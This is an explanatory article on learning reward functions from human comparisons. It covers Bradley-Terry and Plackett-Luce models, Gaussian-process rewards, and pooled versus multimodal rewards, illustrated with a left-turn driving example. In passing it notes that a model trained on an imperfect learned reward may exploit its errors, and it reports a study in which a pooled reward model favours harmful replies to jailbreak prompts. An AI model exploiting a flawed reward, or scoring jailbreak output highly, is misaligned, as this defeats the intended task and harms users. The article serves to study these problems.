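# Learning rewards from a user who accepts two distinct good behaviours

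## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and a left turn with two good answers

Reward learning is a way to tell a machine what to do without writing the goal as a formula. People judge examples of the machine's behaviour, a program works out a scoring rule that would explain their judgements, and the machine then looks for behaviour that scores well. Roboticists use the method for driving and for handling objects, and developers of language models use it to train chatbots on human preferences. The usual version fits a single scoring rule to all the judgements, which assumes that they agree apart from random slips. Sometimes they don't, because people can accept two quite different behaviours as good and still differ over which is better.

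*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022), a doctoral thesis on robots that learn from human comparisons, illustrates the problem with a left turn. A driver is turning across oncoming traffic, and a truck hides an approaching car until the driver reaches the junction. An aggressive driver accelerates and finishes the turn before the other car arrives. A timid driver creeps forward and brakes hard on seeing the car. Both avoid an accident, but a driver who compromises between the two may be too slow to get across and too fast to stop.

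A is the aggressive turn, T is the timid turn, and C is the in-between turn that ends in the accident. Everybody ranks C last. Some people rank the three A ≻ T ≻ C, where ≻ means "is better than", and others rank them T ≻ A ≻ C.

The scene comes from *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving* (Cao, Bıyık and colleagues, 2020), which studies situations where a small change calls for a very different action. The driver can go if the oncoming car slows down, but has to stop and yield if it is slightly faster. A compromise between going and stopping is worse than either, so a program that only imitates a mixture of aggressive and timid drivers fails at this junction.

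### Behaviours, features and rewards

People compare behaviours, each of which is one complete course of action, such as one way of making the left turn from the approach to the far side of the junction. In technical papers, a behaviour is called a trajectory and written as a sequence of states and actions.

A feature is a measured property of a behaviour. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) needed features to distinguish aggressive from defensive driving. For a left turn at a traffic light, they used how far from the intersection the driver starts to brake, the time to stop, the average speed over the last 20 metres, the speed at the intersection, and the highest speed during the turn.

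A reward function gives each behaviour a single number, and a higher number means a better behaviour. The simplest kind is linear: it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Cao and colleagues sketch their two kinds of driver in much this way, with one term $E$ for efficiency and one term $S$ for safety:

$$R = \alpha E + (2-\alpha)S$$

An aggressive driver has an $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, so efficiency counts for more. A timid driver has an $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Some invented scores show how each driver would rate the same three behaviours.

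| Behaviour | Efficiency | Safety | Aggressive reward (α = 1.5) | Timid reward (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| T | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two drivers agree on every measurement and differ only in the weights. Both rank C last because the safety score already accounts for the crash.

### Why ask people to compare

Nobody knows the weights in advance, so the program has to infer them from people. One way is to watch people do the task, but Basu and colleagues found that people may not want a car to drive the way they do. Fifteen students drove in a simulator and later rode as passengers in simulated cars with four driving styles, one of which was, without their knowing it, their own. On the whole they preferred a more defensive style than theirs. Depending on the task, 80 to 93% chose the style they believed was closest to their own, but 46 to 67%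 were wrong about which style that was. The study was small, and a simulator that doesn't move may dull the sense of speed, but I think the problem is plausible enough to take seriously.

Demonstrations can also be hard to give. Bıyık gives the example of robot arms with many joints, which most people cannot steer well by hand.

Comparisons are useful because people can often recognise a good behaviour that they could not produce. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors typically answered in three to five seconds. About an hour of such feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The same reasoning applies to language models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note that choosing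 between two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

The case against asking for scores is weaker. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people in some domains, but *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) describes the general claim that they are easier as an assumption. In its experiments with simulated feedback, several other kinds of feedback, including ratings, performed well relative to comparisons. In a user study reported in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people who rated stretches of simulated movement did not generally find it difficult. Comparisons still have the advantage that nobody has to decide what a seven out of ten means.

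A drawback of comparisons is that each answer carries little information. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) allowed five queries for each kind of feedback and measured how wide a range of reward weights still fitted the answers. Demonstrations left the narrowest range, because one demonstration rules out many alternatives while one comparison adds a single constraint. With unlimited feedback the order reversed, and comparisons left the narrowest range.

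### From comparisons to numbers

People are not perfectly consistent, so a program needs a rule that links rewards to the chance of each answer. The most common one in training language models, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is the Bradley-Terry model. For A and T it reads:

$$P(A \succ T) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(T)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A)-R(T))}}$$

Under the aggressive reward in the table, A has 5 and T has 3. The gap is 2, so a person with this reward picks A over T with probability $1/(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$. Between A and C the gap is 5, and the person picks A more than 99% of the time. With no gap, the person picks each option half the time. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points predicts how often one player beats the other.

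The predictions depend only on the gaps between rewards. Adding 100 to all three rewards changes none of them, so the absolute level of a reward can't be learned from comparisons. Bıyık also multiplies the rewards by a "rationality coefficient", which expresses how reliably people choose the better option. Halving this coefficient lowers the 88% to 73%.

To learn a reward, the program uses the formula in reverse, starting with a guess at the weights, computing how probable the recorded answers would be under that guess, and adjusting the weights to make those answers more probable. The standard penalty for each answer is the negative logarithm of its probability. If the chosen behaviour's reward is already 2 higher than the other's, the penalty is about 0.13. If it is 2 lower, the penalty is about 2.13, and the weights change much more. For a linear reward, as Liu and colleagues explain,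 this amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the features of the two behaviours. For a language model, developers usually replace the last layer of a pretrained model with one that outputs a single number. Bıyık mostly instead keeps a probability for every possible setting of the weights and updates it after each answer by Bayes' rule. This takes more computation, but it shows where the robot is still uncertain.

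A person can also rank several behaviours at once. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, use the Plackett-Luce model for this, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best of the three behaviours, then the better of the two that remain, and the last one falls into place:

$$P(A \succ T \succ C) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(T)}+e^{R(C)}} \times \frac{e^{R(T)}}{e^{R(T)}+e^{R(C)}}$$

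With the aggressive reward, the first fraction is about 0.876 and the second about 0.953, so this ranking has a probability of about 83%. The ranking T ≻ A ≻ C has a probability of about 12% under the same reward, and the four rankings that do not put C last share the remaining 5%. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case with two options. The two models agree on A and T, since the probabilities of the three rankings with A above T add up to the same 88%.

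Because of that 12%, a single ranking is not enough to determine which reward a person has. Someone who ranks T first may have the timid reward, or may have the aggressive reward and have made an unlikely choice.

### From a reward to an action

In the simplest case, a robot acts on a reward function by using a planner that searches the possible behaviours and carries out the one with the highest reward. Given the aggressive reward, it chooses A. It would still choose A if A's reward were only 0.01 higher than T's, so the size of the difference affects how often people pick A but not how often the robot does.

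When there are too many behaviours to search, developers use reinforcement learning. The program learns by trial and error: it tries actions, the learned reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. For language models, developers add a term to the objective that penalises moving too far from the starting model. Liu and colleagues explain that a learned reward is imperfect, so a model trained on it without this penalty may exploit its errors without getting better at the task.

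### Peaks and modes

The possible left turns range in speed from T, the slowest, through C to A, the fastest. The aggressive reward is 3 at T, falls to 0 at C and rises to 5 at A, so it has two peaks. A peak is a behaviour whose reward, under a single reward function, is higher than that of the behaviours close to it.

A mode is one of several reward functions from which the feedback comes. The aggressive column of the table is one mode and the timid column is another, and each has two peaks. If someone always ranks A ≻ T ≻ C, apart from slips, their answers come from one mode with two peaks. A collection of answers in which A ≻ T ≻ C and T ≻ A ≻ C are both common probably comes from two modes. Bıyık sometimes also writes "modes" for peaks.

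Modes can be different people, such as the users of a household robot who want it to put a banana on different shelves. They can also be one person at different times, as in Myers and colleagues' example of a usually timid driver who is in a hurry.

A unimodal reward model explains all the feedback by one reward function, however many peaks that function has. A multimodal reward model has several reward functions, each with a mixing weight, which is the share of the feedback that it produces. If three quarters of the rankings come from the aggressive mode, its mixing weight is 0.75. "Multimodal" in this sense has nothing to do with systems that handle both images and text. (Larian and colleagues use the word in yet another way, for learning from several kinds of feedback.)

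The standard approach to reward learning for language models is unimodal. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), developers fit one reward function to comparisons from many annotators, even though each annotator may have their own.

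## One reward with two peaks: what a nonlinear reward can and cannot express

A single reward function can rank both left turns above the accident, depending on its features and how it combines them. A weighted sum of efficiency and safety scores was enough, but one fails if speed is the only feature.

### Speed as the only feature

Let $x$ be the speed of the turn, on a scale that puts T at −1, C at 0 and A at +1. A linear reward then has the form $R(x) = wx + b$. The rewards of T, C and A are $b - w$, $b$ and $b + w$, so

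$$R(C) = \frac{R(A) + R(T)}{2}$$

C's reward is an average of A's and T's, so no value of $w$ can put C below both, although everybody ranks it last. A positive $w$ gives the order A ≻ C ≻ T, a negative $w$ gives T ≻ C ≻ A, and a $w$ of zero gives a three-way tie.

Suppose a driver compares the three pairs equally often and always picks A over T, A over C and T over C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the weight that best fits these answers is about 0.76. With that weight, the program predicts that the driver would choose the crash over the timid turn 68% of the time, though the driver never does. More answers of the same kind would not change the weight. The robot would still choose A, so the error might go unnoticed until A was ruled out, for example because the car could not accelerate hard enough. The robot would then choose the crash over the timid turn.

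A squared term repairs this:

$$R(x) = 0.5x + 4.5x^2$$

Now A gets 5, T gets 4 and C gets 0. (Weights of 1 and 4 would give 5, 3 and 0, the rewards of the aggressive driver in the earlier table.) The curve is high at both ends and low in the middle. It is nonlinear in speed but still a weighted sum if $x^2$ counts as a second feature, so a program can learn its two weights the same way it learns those of any linear reward.

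A collision feature $k$, equal to 1 if the cars crash and 0 if they don't, works too. The reward $0.5x - 4.5k$ gives 0.5 to A, −0.5 to T and −4.5 to C. The gaps are the same as with the squared term, so the predicted answers are too. A linear reward's features therefore determine what it can express.

Designers of driving rewards often put the nonlinearity into the features. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues used a weighted sum of features that included $-(v-1)^2$, which is highest when the speed $v$ is 1, and a collision term that drops steeply near the other car. They then trained a small neural network to learn one more feature from each driver's answers. Adding it improved the predictions for 14 of 15 licensed drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose answers the hand-written features already predicted best. For one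 driver, the learned feature peaked sharply at driving straight ahead, a shape that the hand-written heading feature did not have.

However, a nonlinear function cannot make up for missing information. Any function of speed alone gives two turns at the same speed the same reward, even if one ends in a crash because the oncoming car was slightly faster.

### Learning the shape with a Gaussian process

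A designer who adds a squared term has to know in advance which one the reward needs. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) instead learn the shape of the reward from the user's answers. They use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions.

Before the first answer, the program assumes that the rewards of any list of behaviours follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero. A rule called the kernel sets how closely the rewards of two behaviours move together, and the standard version used here depends on the distance between their features:

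$$k(x, x') = e^{-\theta (x - x')^2}$$

With $\theta = 1$, the covariance is 0.37 for A and C, one step apart, and 0.02 for A and T, two steps apart. Similar speeds therefore tend to have similar rewards, while the reward of A gives almost no information about the reward of T. But under a linear reward with speed as its only feature, any change of the weight that raises A relative to C lowers T relative to C by the same amount.

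Comparisons can't determine the absolute level of a reward, so Bıyık and colleagues set the reward of one arbitrary behaviour to zero and subtract a second term from the kernel to account for this. If C is that behaviour and $\theta$ is 1, the prior probability that A and T are both better than C is 23%, whereas it is zero for a reward that is linear in speed.

The next ingredient is a rule for how people answer. Instead of the Bradley-Terry model, Bıyık and colleagues use the probit model:

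$$P(A \succ T) = \Phi\left(\frac{R(A) - R(T)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The formula describes a person who perceives each reward with normally distributed error of standard deviation $\sigma$ and picks the option whose reward looks higher. This model behaves similarly to Bradley-Terry. With $\sigma = 1$ and a reward gap of 2, the person picks the better option 92% of the time, against 88% under Bradley-Terry.

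Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior by the probability of every recorded answer. The result is not a normal distribution, and nobody can compute with it exactly, so the program uses the Laplace approximation. It looks for the list of reward values $f$ that makes the following sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_i \log \Phi\left(\frac{f(\text{chosen}_i) - f(\text{rejected}_i)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right) - \frac{1}{2} f^\top K^{-1} f$$

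The sum over answers is higher when the function fits them well. The last term, in which $K$ is the table of kernel values, penalises functions that were improbable before any answers were given, for example because they jump between similar behaviours. The maximum is the best estimate of the reward. The curvature there gives the uncertainty, because if the sum falls steeply on all sides, few other values fit the answers well. The covariance is $(K^{-1} + W)^{-1}$, where $W$ holds the negative second derivatives of the sum over answers. Expectation propagation would be more accurate but slower.

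In the left-turn example, two answers are enough to give the estimated reward two peaks. With $\theta$ and $\sigma$ both equal to 1, and C at zero, one answer of A ≻ C and one of T ≻ C put the best estimate at 0.34 for both A and T. A third answer, A ≻ T, raises A to 0.64 and lowers T to 0.05.

### Choosing the next question

One comparison gives at most one bit of information, so it matters which pairs the program shows. Bıyık and colleagues choose the pair with the highest expected information gain:

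$$I = H(\text{answer} \mid \text{data}) - \mathbb{E}_f\left[H(\text{answer} \mid f)\right]$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is high when the program cannot predict the answer. The second is high when the person would be unsure of their answer even if the program knew their reward exactly. A good question is therefore one that the person can answer easily but whose answer the program cannot predict.

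If the program showed the same behaviour twice, it could not predict the answer better than chance, but the person would also be choosing at random. Each uncertainty is one bit, so subtracting the person's from the program's leaves zero, and the program never has a reason to ask this question. An older method, which tries to rule out as many reward weights as possible with each answer, can select such questions.

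In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, a longer journal version of the work, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) report that the method took more than 80 seconds on average to choose one question from a pool of 1,000 behaviours. A faster variant can be used if the robot needs only the best behaviour, not the reward of every behaviour. It always includes the current best guess in the pair and searches only for the other behaviour, which takes 0.12 seconds. In a driving simulation, this variant found good behaviours sooner, but the full method did better in the end. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that the variant may explore too little in regions whose reward it underestimates. With a two-peaked reward, I would expect this to make the variant settle near the lower peak before finding the higher one.

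### Simulations and mini-golf

The 2020 experiments used two simulated tasks. In one, the robot drives while another car cuts in front of it, and the reward depends on distance to the other car, speed, heading and distance to the nearest lane centre. In the other, the robot hits a falling capsule towards one of two baskets, and the reward depends on how far the capsule travels and how often it flips. The simulated people had rewards that were either linear or quadratic in these features, with five random rewards of each kind. They answered up to 200 questions.

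When the true reward was quadratic, the Gaussian process predicted the answers better than the linear model, whose accuracy varied widely depending on how close to linear the true reward was. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up after some extra questions.

That did not hold with more features. The journal version added a simulated swimming robot with ten features that nobody had designed for the purpose, mostly raw angles, velocities and torques averaged over time. When the true reward was linear, the Gaussian process was still behind the linear model after 200 questions, though it was improving. The kernel encodes only the assumption that similar behaviours have similar rewards, and in ten dimensions few behaviours are similar to one another. Large numbers of answers also cause problems, because the program has to invert a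 matrix that grows with the number of answers.

In the experiment with real people, a robot arm played a variant of mini-golf, hitting a ball towards eight targets. Each of ten users gave every target a different score from 2 to 9. The robot was not given the scores or the targets' locations. It could vary only the speed and angle of the shot, which were the two features.

A linear reward is a poor fit for this task. It can favour a harder or softer shot and an angle further left or right, but not a medium speed or angle. Its maximum therefore always lies near a corner of the range of possible shots, never at a target near the middle. A linear reward could work with more features, such as the distance from the ball to each target, but then somebody would have to tell the robot where the targets are.

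Each user answered 50 questions. Fifteen answers trained a Gaussian process with questions chosen by information gain, fifteen trained a linear reward with questions chosen the same way, and fifteen trained a Gaussian process with random questions. The last five answers tested the predictions. The robot then played the shot with the highest value under each learned reward, and the user rated it from 1 to 9. The table gives means and standard errors.

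| Learned reward | Correct predictions | Rating of the final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| Linear, chosen questions | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |

The first row is significantly better than the other two on both measures, at the 5% level. The evidence on predictions is thin, since five test questions for ten users make 50 answers, and a difference of 0.12 is six answers. The ratings are more informative. The linear reward predicted comparisons as well as the Gaussian process with random questions, yet its shots got lower ratings. This makes sense because a robot acts on the maximum of the reward, which is where the linear reward goes wrong. But ten users are too few to be sure of that explanation, and a linear reward was bound to do badly on this task.

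### Two peaks, but one order

The mini-golf users could like two targets on opposite sides and dislike everything between them. Each user had fixed eight different scores before the first question, so they could not change their minds about which of the two targets was better.

Bıyık draws the general distinction between nonlinear and multimodal rewards in the thesis that introduced the left-turn example. A nonlinear reward lets a user prefer both A and T to C. But the existing methods for learning nonlinear rewards are still built for a user who consistently favours one of the two good turns, with either A ≻ T ≻ C or T ≻ A ≻ C throughout. A multimodal reward model allows a mix of the two orders.

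The quadratic reward makes the restriction easy to see. Write it as $R(x) = bx + cx^2$. The squared term contributes the same amount to A and to T, so it cancels when they are compared:

$$R(A) - R(T) = 2b$$

A large $c$ ranks C last, and the sign of $b$ determines which turn ranks first. A reward function has only one $b$, which can be positive, negative or zero but can't change sign from one answer to another.

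A person who prefers A to T throughout may still pick T by mistake. Under the Bradley-Terry model, with rewards of 5 for A and 4 for T, such a person picks T over A 27% of the time. But when some people really prefer T to A, a single reward cannot represent their preference and can only shrink the gap between A and T.

It is tempting to treat nonlinear and multimodal rewards as two strengths of the same remedy, but each solves a problem that the other leaves untouched:

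| | One reward function | Two reward functions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, speed only | C in the middle, with either A or T always first | C in the middle, with A first in one mode and T first in the other |
| Quadratic in speed | C can be last, with either A or T always first | C can be last, with A first in one mode and T first in the other |

Adding a second linear reward in speed produces two drivers who disagree about A and T, but both prefer the accident to one of the safe turns. The multimodal method of Myers and colleagues uses a linear reward for every mode, so at this junction it would need a feature that registers the crash. They also note that earlier Gaussian process methods in robotics, though flexible, had always assumed a single reward function.

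Real users differ in this way. Bıyık also asked people to compare throws in the simulated task with the two baskets. Most preferred the far basket, and some of those would still rather hit the near one than miss both. Three preferred the near basket. A separate reward function for each person can represent these preferences, because no single function has to rank the baskets both ways.

### Why methods assume one order

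The assumption follows from the definition of a reward function, which gives each behaviour one number and so puts all behaviours in one order. In practice, this helps a planner because the rewards can't form a cycle, with A above T, T above C and C above A, and there is always a best behaviour to look for.

Recent work still starts from a single reward. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses one neural network to assign a reward to each step of a behaviour, then adds these rewards into a total. A vision-language model ranks the behaviours, and training fits the totals to the rankings with the Bradley-Terry or the Plackett-Luce model. A ranking can contain many behaviours, but the same set of totals has to account for every position in it.

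A single reward also makes the fitting easier. For a linear reward, let $d$ be the difference between the features of the chosen and the rejected behaviour. The log-probability of the answer is

$$\log p = -\log\left(1 + e^{-w \cdot d}\right)$$

The second derivative of the log-probability with respect to $w \cdot d$ is $-p(1-p)$, which is never positive. The log-probability therefore never curves upwards as the weights change, and neither does a sum of such functions. This makes the likelihood log-concave, so a program can climb from any starting weights without getting stuck at a second-best solution. The Plackett-Luce likelihood is also log-concave when the reward is linear, and the probit likelihood is log-concave in the reward values. This gives the Gaussian process's search a single maximum on which to build the Laplace approximation.

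With a mixture of two rewards, the likelihood is no longer log-concave. Suppose 75% of the answers come from an aggressive mode, in which A's reward is 2 above T's, and 25% come from a timid mode, in which it is 2 below. The mixture predicts that people pick A over T 69% of the time. The numbering of the modes is arbitrary, so swapping their rewards and shares gives a second setting that fits equally well. Halfway between the two settings, both modes have the same share and a reward gap of zero, so the prediction is 50%. If 69% of the recorded answers favour A, the average penalty (negative log-likelihood) is about 0.62 at either setting and 0.69 at the halfway point. A log-concave likelihood would be at least as high at the halfway point as at the two settings.

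The dip caused by swapping labels is harmless in itself, since both solutions describe the same people. But once the likelihood can have dips, a search can also end at a solution that is worse than the best one, and there is no simple way to detect this. This argument matters less for language models, because their rewards come from large neural networks, and the likelihood is not log-concave in those networks' weights even with one reward.

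The other practical reason is the number of answers needed. A linear reward for the four-feature driving task has four weights. Two modes need eight weights and a mixing weight, and three modes need twelve weights and two free mixing weights. The answers are also split among the modes. If a quarter of 100 answers come from the timid mode, only about 25 carry information about the timid reward, and the answers aren't labelled by mode.

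Bıyık and colleagues write that neural-network rewards typically need tens of thousands of comparisons, which is why they chose a Gaussian process for work with real people. Fitting a separate reward to each person would keep different people's preferences apart, but Myers and colleagues object that it uses data inefficiently. Each reward is then fitted to one person's answers alone, even when many people share the same preferences. Fitting one reward to everybody uses every answer, which is an advantage as long as the answers come from one reward.

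## What a single reward learns from conflicting rankings

A short argument suggests that one reward function cannot cope with the left turn:

1. The rankings A ≻ T ≻ C and T ≻ A ≻ C are both common among the answers.
2. The model gives each behaviour one score and so puts them all in one order, apart from ties.
3. Therefore the model cannot predict both rankings with confidence.

This conclusion is about predictions, but it is easily misread as a claim about what the robot will do. Myers and colleagues write that a robot that learns one reward from several people is likely to fail at its task because their preferences are inconsistent. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, draws users as clusters of points and the single reward as a point in the sparse region between them, where it represents nobody. At the junction,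 driving in a way that falls between aggressive and timid can cause the accident.

A pooled reward is the single reward learned by fitting a unimodal model to feedback from several modes. We can calculate whether it leads a robot into the accident.

### Two safe turns and a flexible reward

Suppose half of the answers come from an aggressive mode, which gives rewards of 2 to A, 0 to T and −2 to C. The other half come from a timid mode, which gives 0 to A, 2 to T and −2 to C. People answer according to the Bradley-Terry model, they compare each pair equally often, and the number of answers is unlimited. The single reward can give the three behaviours any scores.

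| Comparison | Aggressive mode | Timid mode | All answers | Pooled reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over T | 88% | 12% | 50% | 50% |
| A over C | 98% | 88% | 93% | 93% |
| T over C | 88% | 98% | 93% | 93% |

A and T get the same pooled reward because the answers are symmetric between them. To match the 93% preference over C, that reward must exceed C's by $\ln(0.931/0.069) \approx 2.6$. The accident therefore gets a much lower pooled reward than either.

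A single reward loses the fact that each mode strongly prefers its own turn. A robot that maximises this reward has no reason to prefer A or T. Real answers rarely split exactly evenly, though, and a chance majority of 53 to 47 would make the robot choose A every time. Drivers would then get an average reward of 1 from the turn, when each could have had 2 from their preferred turn.

The pooled reward matches the pooled percentages exactly, so the pairwise answers show no sign of a problem. People who all found A and T equally good would produce the same percentages. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* makes this point about data with only one comparison from each person.

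*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single Bradley-Terry model fitted to several groups has an error that remains however flexible the model is. The error grows with the variance of the groups' choice probabilities. For A against T, the average penalty is 0.69 under the pooled reward and would be 0.37 for a program given each driver's mode.

But a model with two rewards also predicts 50% when there is no information about who is answering, so its loss is the same 0.69. It predicts better once there is some evidence of who is answering. If people rank all three turns, both models give A ≻ T ≻ C a probability of about 44%. If a driver has given this ranking once and stays in the same mode, the model with two rewards gives the same ranking a probability of 68% the next time, while the single reward still gives it 44%. Step 3 of the argument matters in this sense.

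### A linear reward in speed

Let the reward be linear in speed again, $R(x) = wx$, with T at −1, C at 0 and A at +1. If half of the answers come from a mode with a weight of 2 and half from a mode with a weight of −2, the answers split evenly on every pair and the best single weight is zero. All three behaviours then get the same reward, so the robot cannot use it to choose between them.

Each of those modes ranks the accident second, but the drivers in the table, who rank it last, give the same result. Write $s(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ for the Bradley-Terry probability at a reward gap of $z$. The best weight is the one at which the slope of the log-likelihood is zero:

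$$\underbrace{(0.931 - s(w))}_{A \text{ and } C} - \underbrace{(0.931 - s(-w))}_{T \text{ and } C} + \underbrace{2\,(0.5 - s(2w))}_{A \text{ and } T} = 0$$

The solution is $w = 0$ because the comparisons of A with C push the weight up exactly as much as the comparisons of T with C push it down. The accident therefore gets the same reward as both safe turns, although 93% of the answers rank each safe turn above the accident.

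If 60% of the answers come from the aggressive mode, the weight becomes about 0.12 and the order is A ≻ C ≻ T. The model predicts that 53% of people would choose the crash over the timid turn, but 92% choose the timid turn. The robot still chooses A.

In social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, a method violates unanimity if it reverses a preference everyone shares. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* presents a proof that linear rewards can do this, whether the program fits them with the Bradley-Terry penalty or with many similar ones, and reports an extension to richer families of rewards. The same weights apply to every comparison, so a disputed preference with more influence on the fit can override a unanimous one. At the junction, the unanimous preferences against C almost cancel, so the dispute over A and T determines the weight.

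### A safe turn in between

On another day the oncoming car is further away, and a turn at moderate speed, M, is perfectly safe. The aggressive mode gives A, M and T rewards of 3, 1 and −3. The timid mode gives them −3, 1 and 3. With equal shares, M's chance of winning against A is

$$\frac{s(1-3) + s(1+3)}{2} = \frac{0.119 + 0.982}{2} \approx 0.55$$

M's result against T is the same, while A and T split evenly. The pooled reward therefore places M, which is nobody's first choice, about 0.2 above both A and T.

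Whether this is an error depends on whether the robot can tell who is in the car. M gives every driver a reward of 1, while A and T each give half of the drivers 3 and the other half −3, which averages zero. If the robot cannot tell the drivers apart, M is a sensible choice. If it can, M gives every driver 2 less than the behaviour they prefer. Gârbacea's picture fits this case better than the accident does, and Gârbacea similarly complains that language models give answers that satisfy everyone only partly.

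For two modes with equal shares, $s(a) + s(b)$ is greater than 1 exactly when $a + b$ is greater than 0, so the majority on each pair favours the behaviour with the higher average reward. M beats A and T because its average is higher than theirs. A behaviour that both modes rank last, such as C, has the lowest average and cannot win, even if it lies between the two modes.

The lead of 0.2 may be larger in practice. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, many language model developers replace the split answers on each pair with the majority's answer before fitting. M's 55% then becomes 100%, so the data no longer show that the choice was close.

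### The average win rate

A general result in *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains these fits. The paper studies "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is answering. It proves that the pooled Bradley-Terry reward ranks behaviours by their average win rate, the chance that a behaviour beats another picked at random.

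The proof is short. At the best fit, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the reward of each behaviour $a$ is zero, which means that

$$\sum_{b \neq a} s(r(a) - r(b)) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $a$ if it meets every other behaviour once. The right side is the number it actually gets, on average. If we add half a win to both sides for a comparison of $a$ with itself, the left side becomes $f(r(a))$, where $f(t) = \sum_b s(t - r(b))$ is the same function for every behaviour. Since $f$ always increases with $t$, a behaviour with more wins has a higher reward.

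Voting theorists call this way of ranking the Borda count. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets a point each time a voter ranks a rival below them.

The theorem assumes unlimited answers, pairs picked uniformly at random, and a reward that can take any value for each behaviour. The reward that is linear in speed does not meet the last condition. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) restates the theorem for leaderboards that rank AI models by votes, and notes that the result may fail if some pairs get more votes than others.

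Even when all the conditions hold, the order depends on which behaviours are in the pool. With the rewards from the example with M and 60% of the answers coming from the aggressive mode, A wins 57% of its comparisons, M 55% and T 38%, so A comes first. Adding two turns almost identical to T raises M's win rate to 59% and A's to 58%, because M beats T-like turns 64% of the time and A beats them 60% of the time. M now comes first, although preferences between A and M haven't changed.

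Near-duplicate answers can change the learned reward. This is a realistic worry for language models, because a model asked the same question many times often gives one answer in many wordings. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a fix that gives an answer less weight in fitting the reward when many others are similar to it. This keeps the reward stable when near-duplicates appear, but the developer has to decide which answers count as similar.

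Win rates can also rank behaviours differently from average rewards. In the example with 60% aggressive answers, M has an average reward of 1 and A an average of 0.6, yet A ranks first when people compare only the three turns. The Borda count depends mainly on how often a behaviour wins and only a little on the size of each win. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical college admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. A minority badly needs this information, so including it has the higher average value, but the pooled reward favours leaving it out.

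The difference is not always a defect, since giving extra weight to extreme preferences can also be dangerous. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two orders agree if the variation between people is independent and has the same distribution for every behaviour, under a mild further condition. The variation at the junction is not independent, because someone who likes A more than average likes T less. They also show that, in general, no method can always recover the order of average rewards from comparisons alone.

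They also tested pooling on real chatbot replies. In a public dataset, half of the comparisons record which reply was more helpful and half record which was less harmful. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both together, without indicating whether the person had judged helpfulness or harm. They then looked at jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply.

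| Training data | Prefers the harmful reply to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful reply to harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model keeps most of the helpfulness, but it scores the harmful reply higher on a quarter of the jailbreaks. The accident at the junction ranks last on both criteria, whereas a harmful reply is often the more helpful one, so it wins many of the helpfulness comparisons.

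### When the accident comes first

Predicted wins equal actual wins at the best fit, so a flexible pooled reward can't give the accident, C, the highest reward. The model predicts that the behaviour with the highest reward wins at least half of its comparisons, so that behaviour must actually have won at least half, and C loses 93% of its comparisons. This argument holds for any number of modes, even if some pairs are compared more often than others.

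The accident can come first if the form of the reward forces it there. Suppose a designer assumes that there is one ideal speed $m$ and that the reward falls with the squared distance from it:

$$R(x) = -(x - m)^2$$

When $m$ is fitted to the answers of both kinds of driver, it is 0, the speed of the crash. C gets a reward of 0, and A and T get −1 each. Pooling the answers is not the cause, because a reward with a single peak cannot represent even one of these drivers. When $m$ is fitted to the aggressive drivers alone, it is about 0.34, and C still gets a higher reward (−0.12) than A (−0.43).

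Missing comparisons are another risk. If people only compare A with T, their answers give no information about C, so the model's assumptions determine C's reward. If those answers are evenly split, a Gaussian process with a prior mean of zero would assign C, the accident, the same reward as A and T. A reward that is linear in speed would produce the same tie.

So conflicting rankings alone do not steer a robot into the crash. With a flexible reward and comparisons that include C, the cost is a choice between A and T that ignores who is in the car. The accident becomes a danger when the reward has the wrong form or when nobody has compared it with anything. (A program that averages the drivers' speeds instead of their rewards would choose C directly.)

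### Preferences that run in a circle

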